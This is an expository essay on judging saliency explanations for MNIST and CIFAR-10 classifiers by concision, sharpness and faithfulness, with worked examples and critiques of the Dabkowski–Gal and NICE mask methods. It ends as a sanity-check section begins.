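# Judging saliency explanations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by concision, sharp boundaries and faithfulness

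## Saliency maps, the two datasets and the three criteria

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each possible class, such as each of the ten digits. Today's classifiers are neural networks with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a given photograph was classified as "frog". A saliency map is an attempt to explain the classifier's output by giving every pixel a score for how much it matters to that output. People usually view the scores as a second picture beside the original, with brighter pixels for higher scores.

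There are many methods for making saliency maps, and they give different maps for the same picture and classifier, so users have to choose among them. Papers that propose a new method often test it on two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and recommend it because its maps are concise (few pixels carry most of the explanation) and sharp (the marked regions have clean edges). Some also test whether the maps are faithful, meaning that the marked pixels are the ones the classifier relies on. Concision and sharpness can be measured from the map alone, but measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the classifier.

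### The gradient map

The last layer of a classifier outputs a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the raw score of one class. Their reasoning starts from a classifier that merely adds up weighted pixels:

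score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁ is the value of pixel 1, w₁ is its weight for the class, and b is a constant. In this classifier, the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels.

To compute a saliency map, the method runs the image through the network and picks a class, normally the predicted one. It then calculates how much the class score would change per unit of change in each pixel, which takes a single backward pass, and drops the signs. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the method keeps the largest of its three magnitudes. The result is one number per pixel.

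Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score rather than the probability. When describing a related technique that generates a typical image for each class, they explained that a class's probability can rise because the other classes' scores fall, even if its own score stays the same.

A pixel can have a large derivative without contributing anything to the present score. Suppose the score for some class is 2x₁ − 5x₂, and that in the image pixel 1 is white (value 1) and pixel 2 is black (value 0). The gradient map gives pixel 1 a score of 2 and pixel 2 a score of 5. Yet the class score is 2, and all of it comes from pixel 1. Pixel 2 ranks first only because brightening it would lower the score steeply. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, draw the same distinction for a photograph of a car. They explain that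 derivatives show which changes would make the image more or less car-like, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car.

### Maps that rank and masks that cut

A gradient map puts all the pixels in order and leaves open where the important ones end. A mask draws that line. Li and Ji (2019), in *Neural Image Compression and Explanation*, multiply each pixel of an image x by a mask value z, which in their basic formulation is either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and look for the mask that minimises

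classification error on (x × z) + λ × number of non-zero values in z

The first term rewards keeping the parts of the image the classifier needs to predict the correct class. The second applies a penalty λ for each pixel kept, and the third encourages smoothness.

This difference affects how faithfulness is tested. Many tests remove pixels one at a time in order of importance, but a mask of only zeros and ones doesn't rank the pixels it keeps, so the tester has to break the ties somehow. A gradient map does rank pixels, but the tester must choose a cut-off before checking whether the important ones are enough for the classifier.

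### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, white on black. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, so it has 784 pixels with one value each. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels with three values each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

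Researchers use MNIST and CIFAR-10 largely because experiments on them take little computation. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, chose CIFAR-10 because it was complex enough to be interesting and small enough to allow many experiments in reasonable time. Samek and colleagues used full-sized photographs. Two settings of their removal test, on 5,040 images each, took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation, although they altered less than a sixth of each image.

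One pixel in a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image is about 0.1% of the image. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this is close to the share a 9 by 9 block takes up in a standard 224 by 224 photograph (0.16%). Saliency maps at CIFAR-10's scale are blocky under any method, and a clean edge in one is weak evidence of how the same method would behave on a picture seven times as wide.

A worse problem on MNIST is that the usual test of whether a classifier relies on a pixel doesn't work for the background. The test removes the pixel and measures the change in output, and the obvious replacement value on MNIST is black. Background pixels are already black, so "removing" them changes neither the image nor the output, however heavily the classifier relies on empty space. Such reliance makes sense because empty space helps distinguish digits. Samek and colleagues observe that in an image of a 3, the missing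 stroke on the left is strong evidence that the digit isn't an 8.

Masks have the same problem. If black has the value 0, multiplying a background pixel by a mask value has no effect on the image, so any penalty on non-zero mask values will set the mask to zero across the entire background, regardless of how the classifier uses it. This no longer holds if the experimenter first subtracts the average brightness, because zero then means grey, and papers do not always make clear whether this was done. The gradient map can mark black pixels, as pixel 2 showed above, but a deletion test that replaces pixels with black would count those marks as errors.

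### Faithfulness

Tomsett and colleagues define faithfulness, which they call fidelity, as how well an explanation agrees with the way the model works. In practice, a faithful map gives high scores to pixels whose removal greatly lowers the classifier's confidence, and low scores to pixels whose removal hardly changes it. Nobody has the true scores to compare the map with, since the map is supposed to supply them.

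The standard substitute is the deletion test, which Samek and colleagues extended from black-and-white to colour images. Sort the pixels (or small blocks) by their saliency. Overwrite the first with a replacement value, run the classifier, record its output, overwrite the second, and go on for L steps. Starting from the top of the ranking is called MoRF, for "most relevant first", and here a good map should make the output collapse quickly. Starting from the bottom is LeRF, "least relevant first", and a good map should leave the output almost untouched for a long while. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, condenses the run into one number:

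AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum over k from 0 to L of [ f(original image) − f(image after k removals) ]

where f is the classifier's output for the class in question, and the tester then averages the result over all test images. If the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three MoRF removals, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the AOPC is 1.7/4, or about 0.43. A LeRF run that only went down to 0.88 after three removals would score close to zero, which in that direction is the better result.

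The formula uses the map only to rank the pixels. It leaves several choices to the tester, such as how many pixels to overwrite at a time and what to replace them with. Samek and colleagues overwrote blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. Tomsett and colleagues overwrote single CIFAR-10 pixels, once with the dataset mean and once with random colours, and found that such choices can change the measured fidelity considerably. Because AOPC is an average over many images, a method's good score doesn't guarantee that any particular map is faithful.

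AOPC depends on the classifier too. When Samek and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 at successive stages of a network's training, it changed with the network's accuracy. So if both the classifier and the saliency method change, a better AOPC doesn't show that the method is better.

MoRF deletion measures necessity, which is whether removing the marked pixels hurts the classifier's performance. Sufficiency is whether keeping only the marked pixels is enough. A map can pass either test and fail the other, so a paper that reports one has not shown both. If a classifier recognises a 7 when it finds either the top bar or the diagonal, each stroke is sufficient but neither is necessary, and a map that marks only the top bar passes a test of sufficiency and fails a test of necessity. If the classifier requires both strokes, each is necessary but neither is sufficient, and the same map gets the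 opposite results.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but their analysis covers any heat-map explanation. They trace such tests to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which they report without endorsing. The imaginary 7 violates this assumption, because the top bar's contribution depends on whether the diagonal is there. They also recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a method is faithful, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counter-example.

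### Concision

The crudest measure of concision is the share of pixels with a non-zero score. It works well for masks, which contain exact zeros, but it is nearly useless for gradient maps, because almost every pixel has a non-zero derivative, however small, and the measure counts a score of 0.000001 the same as 1. Counting only scores above a threshold avoids this, but then the result depends on the threshold.

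Entropy measures concision without a threshold. Each pixel's share p is the absolute value of its score divided by the sum of all the absolute values, and the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is highest when all pixels have equal shares and 0 when one pixel has a share of 1, so lower entropy means a more concise map.

The most common choice in this literature is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to saliency maps. Take the d scores without their signs, sort them upwards as v(1), v(2), …, v(d), and calculate

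G = 1 − 2 × sum over k of ( v(k) / sum of v ) × ( (d − k + 0.5) / d )

G is 0 when all pixels have the same score and 1 − 1/d when one pixel has the entire score, which is 0.999 for an MNIST image. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and only the Gini index had all six. For example, multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the index. Duplicating the whole set of scores doesn't change it either, so images of different sizes can be compared.

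Another of the six, which Hurley and Rickard call "Babies", is that adding zeros to a set of scores raises the index. This is sensible in general but awkward on MNIST, because the digits have wide black margins and some methods give black pixels a score of exactly zero by construction. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up a pixel's derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the pixel's two values, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero. Chalasani and colleagues acknowledge that maps on MNIST can have a high Gini index even for an ordinary classifier, so they report how much the index rises from one classifier to another.

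The index is easy to raise without changing the explanation. For example, cubing each score in a map of four pixels with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises it.

| | Map (1, 2, 3, 4) | Its cubes (1, 8, 27, 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-zero pixels | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy in bits (at most 2) | 1.85 | 1.28 |
| Gini index (at most 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Order of the pixels | 1st < 2nd < 3rd < 4th | 1st < 2nd < 3rd < 4th |

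For the original map, the sum in the formula is 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.375, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. The same steps give 0.52 for the cubed scores. Taking the tenth power of the scores would raise the index to 0.72, almost the maximum. Cubing makes the map look more concise without changing its faithfulness, because all these maps rank the pixels alike, and MoRF, LeRF and every other test that uses only the ranking must give them identical results.

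Tomsett and colleagues also examine a faithfulness test that depends on the size of the scores. It removes single pixels and correlates the resulting drops in output with the saliency scores. If the true drops were in the proportion 1 : 2 : 3 : 4, the original map would have a correlation of 1 and the cubed map 0.95, so the more concise cubed map would be slightly less faithful by this test.

A map can also become more concise by leaving out features that matter. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduces a method for explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, uses the Gini index as a measure of quality. In its comparison, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline scored about as well as the best methods. The paper suggests, from looking at the maps, that this may be partly because the method wrongly hid some key features. The Gini index alone cannot confirm this or rule it out.

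### Sharpness

There appears to be no standard measure of sharpness. *Quantus*, an open-source Python toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, collects metrics for evaluating explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods, lists Quantus' six groups of metrics as faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. The complexity group is the closest to sharpness. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* lists the metrics in this group as Sparseness, Complexity and Effective Complexity. The project's PyPI page explains them as the Gini index, the entropy of the pixels' shares of the total score, and the number of scores above a threshold. All three measure concision, but they can't measure how sharp an edge is because they ignore the positions of pixels. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels would turn a crisp outline into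 scattered dots without changing any of the three values.

Researchers have most often relied on the reader's eye in place of a measure. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) carefully separate sparsity, stability and faithfulness and give a metric for each, but they also describe some of their maps as "sharper" without giving a metric for sharpness.

Other papers have used measures that do depend on the layout of the map. Samek and colleagues saved their maps as image files and compared file sizes, because a good map should be sparse and orderly and so compress well. On one set of photographs, maps from their preferred method averaged 154 kilobytes and gradient maps 183. File size picks up noise, but it doesn't measure sharpness, since a soft blur also compresses well. Li and Ji penalise the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values during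 training, which favours coherence (connected regions over scattered dots). Other mask methods penalise total variation, a similar quantity that doesn't measure sharpness either. A row of pixels that jumps from 0 to 1 in one step has a total variation of 1, and so does a row that climbs from 0 to 1 in five steps of 0.2.

A direct measure of sharpness would be easy to define, such as the number of pixels over which a map falls from 90% to 10% of its peak. But it would be as easy to inflate as the Gini index. For example, cubing the values in a ramp of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 increases its steepest step from 0.25 to 0.58.

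### Looking right

A reader who finds a map of a handwritten 3 convincing has judged its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's answer was correct. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may act on reasons the model never used. They consider this possibly the worst case.

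They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Reference answers drawn by people, such as an outline of the object in a photograph, don't belong in the test either, because they record what a person thinks the model should use.

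On MNIST, it is especially easy for a saliency map to look right. Samek and colleagues call a map that marks the whole of a handwritten 3 useless as an explanation, because it doesn't show which parts distinguish the digit from an 8 or a 9. Yet such a map does very well on concision and sharp boundaries. If the digit covers 150 of the 784 pixels, the Gini index is 1 − 150/784, or 0.81, and the edges are as sharp as the pixel grid allows. Anyone can produce this map without a classifier by marking every pixel that isn't black.

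## Learned masks judged by eye: Dabkowski and Gal, and NICE

One way to get a mask for an image is to adjust it in small steps until it does what the experimenter wants, starting again for each new image. The other is to train a second neural network that returns a mask for any image in a single pass. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained such a network in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, as did Li and Ji (2019) with a method they call NICE, after the title of their paper. Both papers recommend their masks for how they look, and neither tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 whether the masks are faithful.

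Dabkowski and Gal mainly wanted speed. Searching for a mask normally takes more than 100 steps per image. Their network masks more than a hundred 224 by 224 pixel photographs per second on a standard graphics card. They also argue that a search fits the mask too closely to the image, and that the heavy smoothing needed to compensate leaves the mask blurry.

### Keeping the class and destroying it

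Dabkowski and Gal distinguish two regions that a mask could mark. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification by itself. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region is small and shows a single animal. A person would have trouble recognising it, but it includes part of a face with whiskers, and the classifier gives "seal" a probability of over 90%. The destroying region is much larger, because it has to cover everything that the classifier could still recognise as a seal.

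For the earlier classifier that recognises a 7 by either its top bar or its diagonal, the smallest sufficient region is one stroke and the smallest destroying region is both. For a classifier that requires both strokes, the smallest sufficient region is both and the smallest destroying region is one. Dabkowski and Gal look for a single mask that does well as both a sufficient and a destroying region, because they think it would be the most informative. But that mask covers both strokes for either classifier, so a reader can't tell from it which classifier it explains.

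The double demand also tends to make masks cover whole objects. If a recognisable part of a dog lies outside the mask, the classifier can still detect the dog after the masked region is removed, so the mask has to cover that part too. Most people also expect to see a dog-shaped mask.

### Evidence that the mask adds

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else, and the classifier may react to the replacement. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of painting the removed part green. The classifier may respond to the green as it would to grass, which could raise the probability of animals that usually stand on grass, such as giraffes.

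If a mask M isn't smooth, multiplying an image X by it leaves the mask's fine pattern in the picture. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that makes a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a tabby cat, yet stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Such a mask counts as a destroying region although it removes almost nothing.

Their remedy is to blend the image with an alternative image A:

edited image = X × M + A × (1 − M)

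The masked image shows the original X where the mask is 1 and the alternative A where it is 0. Using a blurred copy of X as the alternative makes it hard for the mask to introduce fine patterns, but much of the evidence survives, since a blurred seashore still looks like a seashore. A random colour with added noise hides more. Each time Dabkowski and Gal's training procedure applies a mask, it draws a new A, which is a strongly blurred copy in half of the cases and a random colour with noise in the other half. The mask network can't tailor its masks to an unpredictable replacement, and Dabkowski and Gal report that varying A greatly improved the masks.

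They kept the training settings for CIFAR-10. If those settings include the blur, which has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, blurring a 32-pixel image leaves little more than blurry colour. The seashore problem is then smaller than on large photographs, but the colour remains, and blue is evidence for a ship or an aeroplane.

Dabkowski and Gal concede that the network could in theory learn to produce adversarial masks even with random replacement. They think this would be hard in practice because the network's structure makes some mask patterns more likely than others.

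### The four-term objective

The network learns to minimise

L(M) = λ₁ × TV(M) + λ₂ × average of M − log f(kept) + λ₃ × f(removed)^λ₄

Here f(kept) is the classifier's probability for the class when only the marked region remains, and f(removed) is its probability when that region is removed. The first term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, and the second penalises the mask's area. The third rewards a high f(kept), and the fourth rewards a low f(removed).

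The exponent λ₄ keeps the fourth term sensitive to changes in low probabilities. With the paper's values, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, reducing f(removed) from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the objective by 1.25. Without the exponent, the same reduction would lower the objective by only 0.45.

The printed weights for smoothness and area, λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.001, are hard to reconcile with the masks in the paper. TV(M) is a sum over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. A crisp 10 by 10 square on a CIFAR-10 image has 40 pairs that differ by 1, so its edges would add 400 to the loss, while its area would add 0.0001. A mask that keeps the entire image would add nothing for smoothness and 0.001 for area, and no gain in the other terms could offset the square's 400. If the two weights were swapped, the square would add 0.04 for its edges and about 1 for its area, which seems much more sensible. Either the paper has the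 weights the wrong way round, or the program scales the terms in a way that the formula leaves out.

The network takes in a class as well as an image, so a user can ask about "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the true class in training, the network learned to ignore it and marked the dominant object. They therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, which an empty mask minimizes.

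This makes the network's mask depend on the class, but the classifier plays no part in those training cases. Suppose the classifier mistakes a frog for a bird, and a user asks which pixels support "bird". The network has learned to return an empty mask for classes that aren't in the picture, whatever the classifier predicts, so it may well return one here, when the user most needs an explanation.

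### The crop metric

To score masks by number, Dabkowski and Gal draw the tightest rectangle around the marked region, cut it out, stretch it to the classifier's input size and run the classifier on it. If a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class, the score is

s = log(a) − log(p)

A lower score is better, and any area fraction a below 0.05 counts as 0.05. For example, if the rectangle covers a quarter of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8, then s = −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16. Halving the area improves the score by as much as doubling the probability.

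Cropping has an advantage over masking here because the classifier never receives the mask's outline or fine pattern, so neither can add evidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs, with GoogLeNet as the classifier, their masks averaged 0.318, compared with 0.451 for gradient maps and 0.645 for a central box covering half the image. Boxes that people drew around the objects did slightly better than the masks, at 0.284.

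These results are decent evidence that the masks enclose sufficient regions on ImageNet. The metric is a poor test of sharpness, since a crisp mask and a ragged one get the same score if they fit the same rectangle. It also doesn't test whether removing the region destroys the classification. The published version of Dabkowski and Gal adds that the metric works best for classifiers that tolerate changes in an object's size and proportions, because the crop has to be stretched.

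Dabkowski and Gal also checked how well boxes around their masks matched boxes drawn by people. The masks failed on 36.9% of the images and the central box on 46.3%. Dabkowski and Gal consider this test useful but imperfect, because saliency is not the same as location. They say that one usually needs only a dog's head to recognise it, but the drawn box also contains the legs and tail.

### CIFAR-10 photographs judged by eye

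For CIFAR-10, Dabkowski and Gal trained a smaller mask network from scratch for 20 epochs. The classifier was a FitNet, a deep, narrow network, with 92% accuracy on the validation images. They printed the maps for some of these images. The preprint's caption describes the images as randomly selected, but the published caption does not.

Dabkowski and Gal give no numbers for these maps, not even their own crop score. They write that the maps are clearly interpretable and that a human could easily recognise the objects after masking, but they don't report anyone else looking at the maps. They also describe their maps in general, naming both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as "easily interpretable, sharp, and free of artifacts".

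They conclude from the look of the CIFAR-10 maps that the mask network works at low resolution and that the FitNet has learned correct representations of the classes. The maps can't support both conclusions, because they show what the FitNet looks at only if they are accurate, and checking their accuracy requires already knowing what the FitNet looks at.

Their own introduction contains a good counter-example to judging a map by whether a person can recognise the object after masking. If polar bears are the only class with snow in the picture, a classifier can get them all right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A faithful map for that classifier would mark the snow, and nobody could recognise a bear in what was left. A network that merely outlined the main object would leave a recognisable bear, so its map would be judged better despite being unfaithful to the classifier.

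A better test would have been easy to run, because the training objective already calculates the class probability from the marked region alone and the probability after that region is removed. Averaging both over the validation images, with a kind of replacement not used in training, would have shown whether the masks do on CIFAR-10 what they were trained to do.

### NICE: a gate for every pixel

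Li and Ji want their masks to explain a classification and to help compress the image by storing unmarked areas at low resolution. They also want explanations to be concise and coherent, which makes them easier for people to understand, so they build both properties into the training objective.

NICE attaches a random gate to every pixel. An open gate lets the pixel through, and a closed gate replaces it. The mask network sets each gate's probability of opening. Training minimises the three-part objective described earlier, where λ₁ weights the expected number of open gates and λ₂ weights the smoothness penalty. The term for open gates is called an L0 penalty because the L0 norm counts non-zero values. The objective does not reward masks whose removal destroys the classification, so NICE looks only for sufficient regions.

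The gates are random because of a technical problem. Training a network requires derivatives, and a gate that is either 0 or 1 has no useful derivative, since a small change in the network's output leaves the gate where it was. The probability that a gate is open does change smoothly. Li and Ji draw the gates from the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma had used to thin out neural networks. For each pixel the mask network outputs a number called log α, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. The gate's value then comes from four steps:

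1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and add log(u/(1 − u)) to log α.
2. Multiply the result by 1.5 and put it through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), which gives a number between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply by 1.2 and subtract 0.1, which stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1.

With log α = 0, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gate values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The stretching and clipping make exact zeros and ones common, while the values in between still provide derivatives for training.

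### Why the edges come out sharp

After training, NICE drops the random draw and computes each mask value directly:

mask value = 1.2 × sigmoid(1.5 × log α) − 0.1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

The expression reaches 0 when the sigmoid equals 1/12. This happens when 1.5 × log α = −log 11, or about −2.4, which puts log α at about −1.6. By symmetry, the expression reaches 1 when log α is about +1.6. Every pixel with log α below about −1.6 therefore gets a mask value of exactly 0, and every pixel with log α above about +1.6 gets exactly 1.

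The table follows a gentle ramp in log α across five neighbouring pixels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log α | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sigmoid of 1.5 × log α | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Mask value after stretching and clipping | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the gate is not 0 in training | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.996 |

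The network's output rises evenly over all five pixels, but the mask goes from 0 to 1 within two steps. The sigmoid causes most of the steepening, and clipping makes the nearly black pixels fully black and the nearly white ones fully white. If log α rises from below −1.6 at one pixel to above +1.6 at the next, the mask goes from 0 to 1 in a single step.

NICE's L0 penalty also discourages intermediate values. Each pixel's penalty is the probability in the last row, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 adds 0.83, almost as much as a pixel with a value of 1. Dabkowski and Gal's area term would add only half as much for that pixel as for one with a value of 1.

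None of these steps uses the classifier. They would produce equally clean edges on a map from an untrained mask network, provided its outputs were large enough. So a sharp edge in a NICE mask is not evidence that the classifier distinguishes between the pixels on either side of it.

### What the smoothness penalties reward

Both methods penalise differences between neighbouring mask values. Li and Ji sum the absolute differences between each pixel and four of its neighbours, two of them diagonal. The formula in both versions of Dabkowski and Gal's paper sums squared differences, although they call the penalty total variation, which usually means a sum of absolute differences.

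When a row of mask values rises from 0 to 1, the absolute differences add up to 1 whether the rise takes one step or several. The squared differences also add up to 1 for a single step, but for four steps of 0.25 they add up to only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. With n equal steps the squared penalty is 1/n, so it decreases as the edge gets wider and blurrier.

It is odd, then, that Dabkowski and Gal's maps look sharp. The weights could explain this. If smoothness really had the weight 0.001, blurring the edges of the 10 by 10 square would lower the loss by at most 0.04, too little to matter beside the classification terms. Their network also combines coarse and fine image features, a design they chose to make the masks precise. On ImageNet, however, it draws its masks at a quarter of the image's resolution and then enlarges them, which limits how sharp an edge can be.

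NICE's penalty also contains a slip. Li and Ji say they apply it to the expected value of each gate, but their formula gives the probability that the gate is not 0. At log α = 0, the expected value is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.83. The penalty still smooths a mask, but one slightly different from the mask NICE displays. The slip had no effect on MNIST, where Li and Ji set λ₂ to 0 and found the masks coherent without the penalty. For Caltech256, a collection of larger photographs in 256 classes, they set λ₂ to 0.01.

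### Ten numbers for every digit

On MNIST, Li and Ji explain a LeNet-5, a small network with 99% accuracy. They keep the classifier fixed while training the mask network, so the masks are at least about the original classifier. A closed gate replaces its pixel with the average brightness of the image. If 150 of the 784 pixels are white and the rest black, the average is a dark grey of 0.19. Removing a black pixel therefore changes the image slightly, whereas it changes nothing in a deletion test that paints pixels black.

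Li and Ji show masks for several values of λ₁. With λ₁ = 1, the masks are almost identical to the digits. With λ₁ = 30, they are sparser and, they say, mark the more influential regions. Li and Ji find gradient maps of the same digits broken up and blurry, and maps from Dabkowski and Gal's method coherent but too smooth. They conclude that their own maps are more concise and coherent and match how people explain their own predictions. They judge all of this by eye, and the claim about matching people's explanations is about plausibility.

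The paper's table of network architectures lists the MNIST mask network as a single entry, "Conv(1,1,3,1,1)". The numbers appear to mean one input channel, one output channel, a filter 3 pixels wide, a step of 1 and a margin of 1. The entries for the classifier support this reading. Its two filter layers use filters 5 pixels wide with no margin, and the resolution halves after each layer, so a 28-pixel image shrinks to 24, 12, 8 and then 4 pixels. With 50 output channels, that makes 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 values, which matches the input size the table gives for the next layer.

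If the reading is right, the entire mask network is a single 3 by 3 filter, with nine weights and probably one constant. It rests on the table's notation alone, and the program that Li and Ji ran may differ. For every pixel, such a network computes

log α = constant + weighted sum of the brightness of the pixel and its eight neighbours

The same ten numbers apply to every pixel of every digit. The classifier influences them during training, but afterwards each mask value depends only on nine neighbouring pixels. Two places with the same nine brightness values therefore get the same mask value, even if one is in a 3 and the other in an 8, and whatever class the classifier predicts.

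Such a mask couldn't show why the classifier chose a 3 over an 8. The missing stroke on the left of a 3 is a patch of black, and the filter gives every patch of black the same value, so the mask would have to mark all of the empty background or none of it. The mask can still respond to local patterns, such as thick strokes or strokes in a certain direction, much as an edge detector does.

The mask can still look excellent. Suppose the filter's nine weights are all 1 and its constant is −4.5, set without training on any classifier, with black as 0 and white as 1. Then log α is the number of white pixels in the 3 by 3 patch, minus 4.5. At a straight edge of a thick stroke, a pixel just inside has six white pixels in its patch, so log α is 1.5 and the mask value is 0.99. Its neighbour just outside has three, so log α is −1.5 and the mask value is 0.01. The mask therefore shows a clean, coherent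 digit with an edge one pixel wide.

One advantage of the small network is that its ten numbers leave very little room for the mask to add evidence of its own, which Dabkowski and Gal worry about, or to signal the class through its shape, which a large mask network trained on the true labels could do.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Li and Ji added CIFAR-10 in the 2020 revision of their paper, where they claim that NICE's maps are more concise and much sharper than Dabkowski and Gal's. Their evidence is a figure that places NICE's maps beside the images and maps from Dabkowski and Gal's CIFAR-10 figure. Reusing those images at least prevented Li and Ji from picking ones that suited their own method.

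But the two sets of maps explain different classifiers: the FitNet for Dabkowski and Gal, and a VGG11 for NICE. The classifier alone can change how large a mask is. When Dabkowski and Gal applied their method to three classifiers on ImageNet, the masks for AlexNet were stronger and slightly larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They suggest that AlexNet, the weakest of the three, needs more evidence. A smaller mask from NICE could therefore be due to the method, the classifier or both.

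Concision in NICE also depends on a setting, λ₁. Raising it closes more gates, so Li and Ji could have made their masks as small as they liked. A fair comparison would fix a level of performance for one classifier on the masked images, and then compare how many pixels each method needs to reach it. Counting non-zero pixels would still favor NICE, because its clipping produces exact zeros, while Dabkowski and Gal's network computes its mask as a ratio that is hardly ever exactly 0. Their maps would count as less concise even if most of their values were tiny.

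The claim about sharpness is more believable. Clipping and an L0 penalty should produce sharper edges than a squared smoothness penalty, and the figure is consistent with that. However, the figure is only evidence about the two mask methods, not about the VGG11.

### The true label and the classifier's mistakes

NICE's training objective measures the classifier's error against the true label. This matters only for misclassified images, where training rewards masks that help the classifier reach the right answer, although the task is to explain the wrong one. The LeNet-5 misclassifies about one MNIST digit in 100, and the Caltech256 classifier misclassifies more than one photograph in five.

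One of these errors is Li and Ji's main example of how NICE helps with diagnosis. The classifier labels a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder as "bread maker". NICE's mask covers both the bird and the feeder, and Li and Ji conclude that the combination of the two confused the classifier. But the mask network receives only the photograph, so it would have returned the same mask if the classifier had given the right answer. The mask therefore can't explain what went wrong. Li and Ji could have tested their explanation by painting over the feeder and checking whether "bread maker" became less probable.

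A simple fix would be to train with the classifier's predicted class instead of the true label, and to have the mask network take that class as a second input, as Dabkowski and Gal's does.

### What speaks for NICE

NICE gives users direct control over the size of the explanation. The L0 penalty increases with the number of pixels kept, and λ₁ sets its weight. With a gradient map, users choose the cut-off themselves, whereas NICE takes the classifier's performance into account as it shrinks the mask.

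It is also fast, because explaining a new image takes one pass through the mask network, while a gradient map takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The speed advantage is especially large if the mask network has only ten parameters.

The best numerical evidence comes from Caltech256. Li and Ji kept the marked regions at full resolution and reduced everything else to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The average file shrank from 87 to 54 kilobytes, and accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.95%, so the masks kept most of what that classifier needed. However, Li and Ji had retrained the classifier's upper layers on such images, which gave it a chance to adapt to the masks. Accuracy was clearly lower with the original classifier, which is the one a user would want explained.

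The revised paper also includes a variant of the deletion test that replaces pixels with random values. This is the closest Li and Ji come to testing faithfulness, but they ran it only on Caltech256. The result doesn't carry over to MNIST or CIFAR-10, because the images, classifiers and mask networks are all different. In the 2019 version, the mask network for Caltech256 has three filter layers with about 48 parameters in total, by the same reading of the table. Each mask value depends on a 22-by-22-pixel window of a 256-by-256-pixel photograph.

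## Saliency maps compared with edge detectors and untrained networks

A brightness filter like NICE's can draw a clean digit without a classifier, so a crisp map may reflect only the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by recomputing maps with classifiers that had random weights or were trained on shuffled labels. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the original classifier learned.

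### Random weights and shuffled labels

The MNIST experiments used two networks. The convolutional network, whose early layers slide small filters over the image, classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The fully connected network, in which each first-layer unit receives all 784 pixels, had an accuracy of 98.7%.

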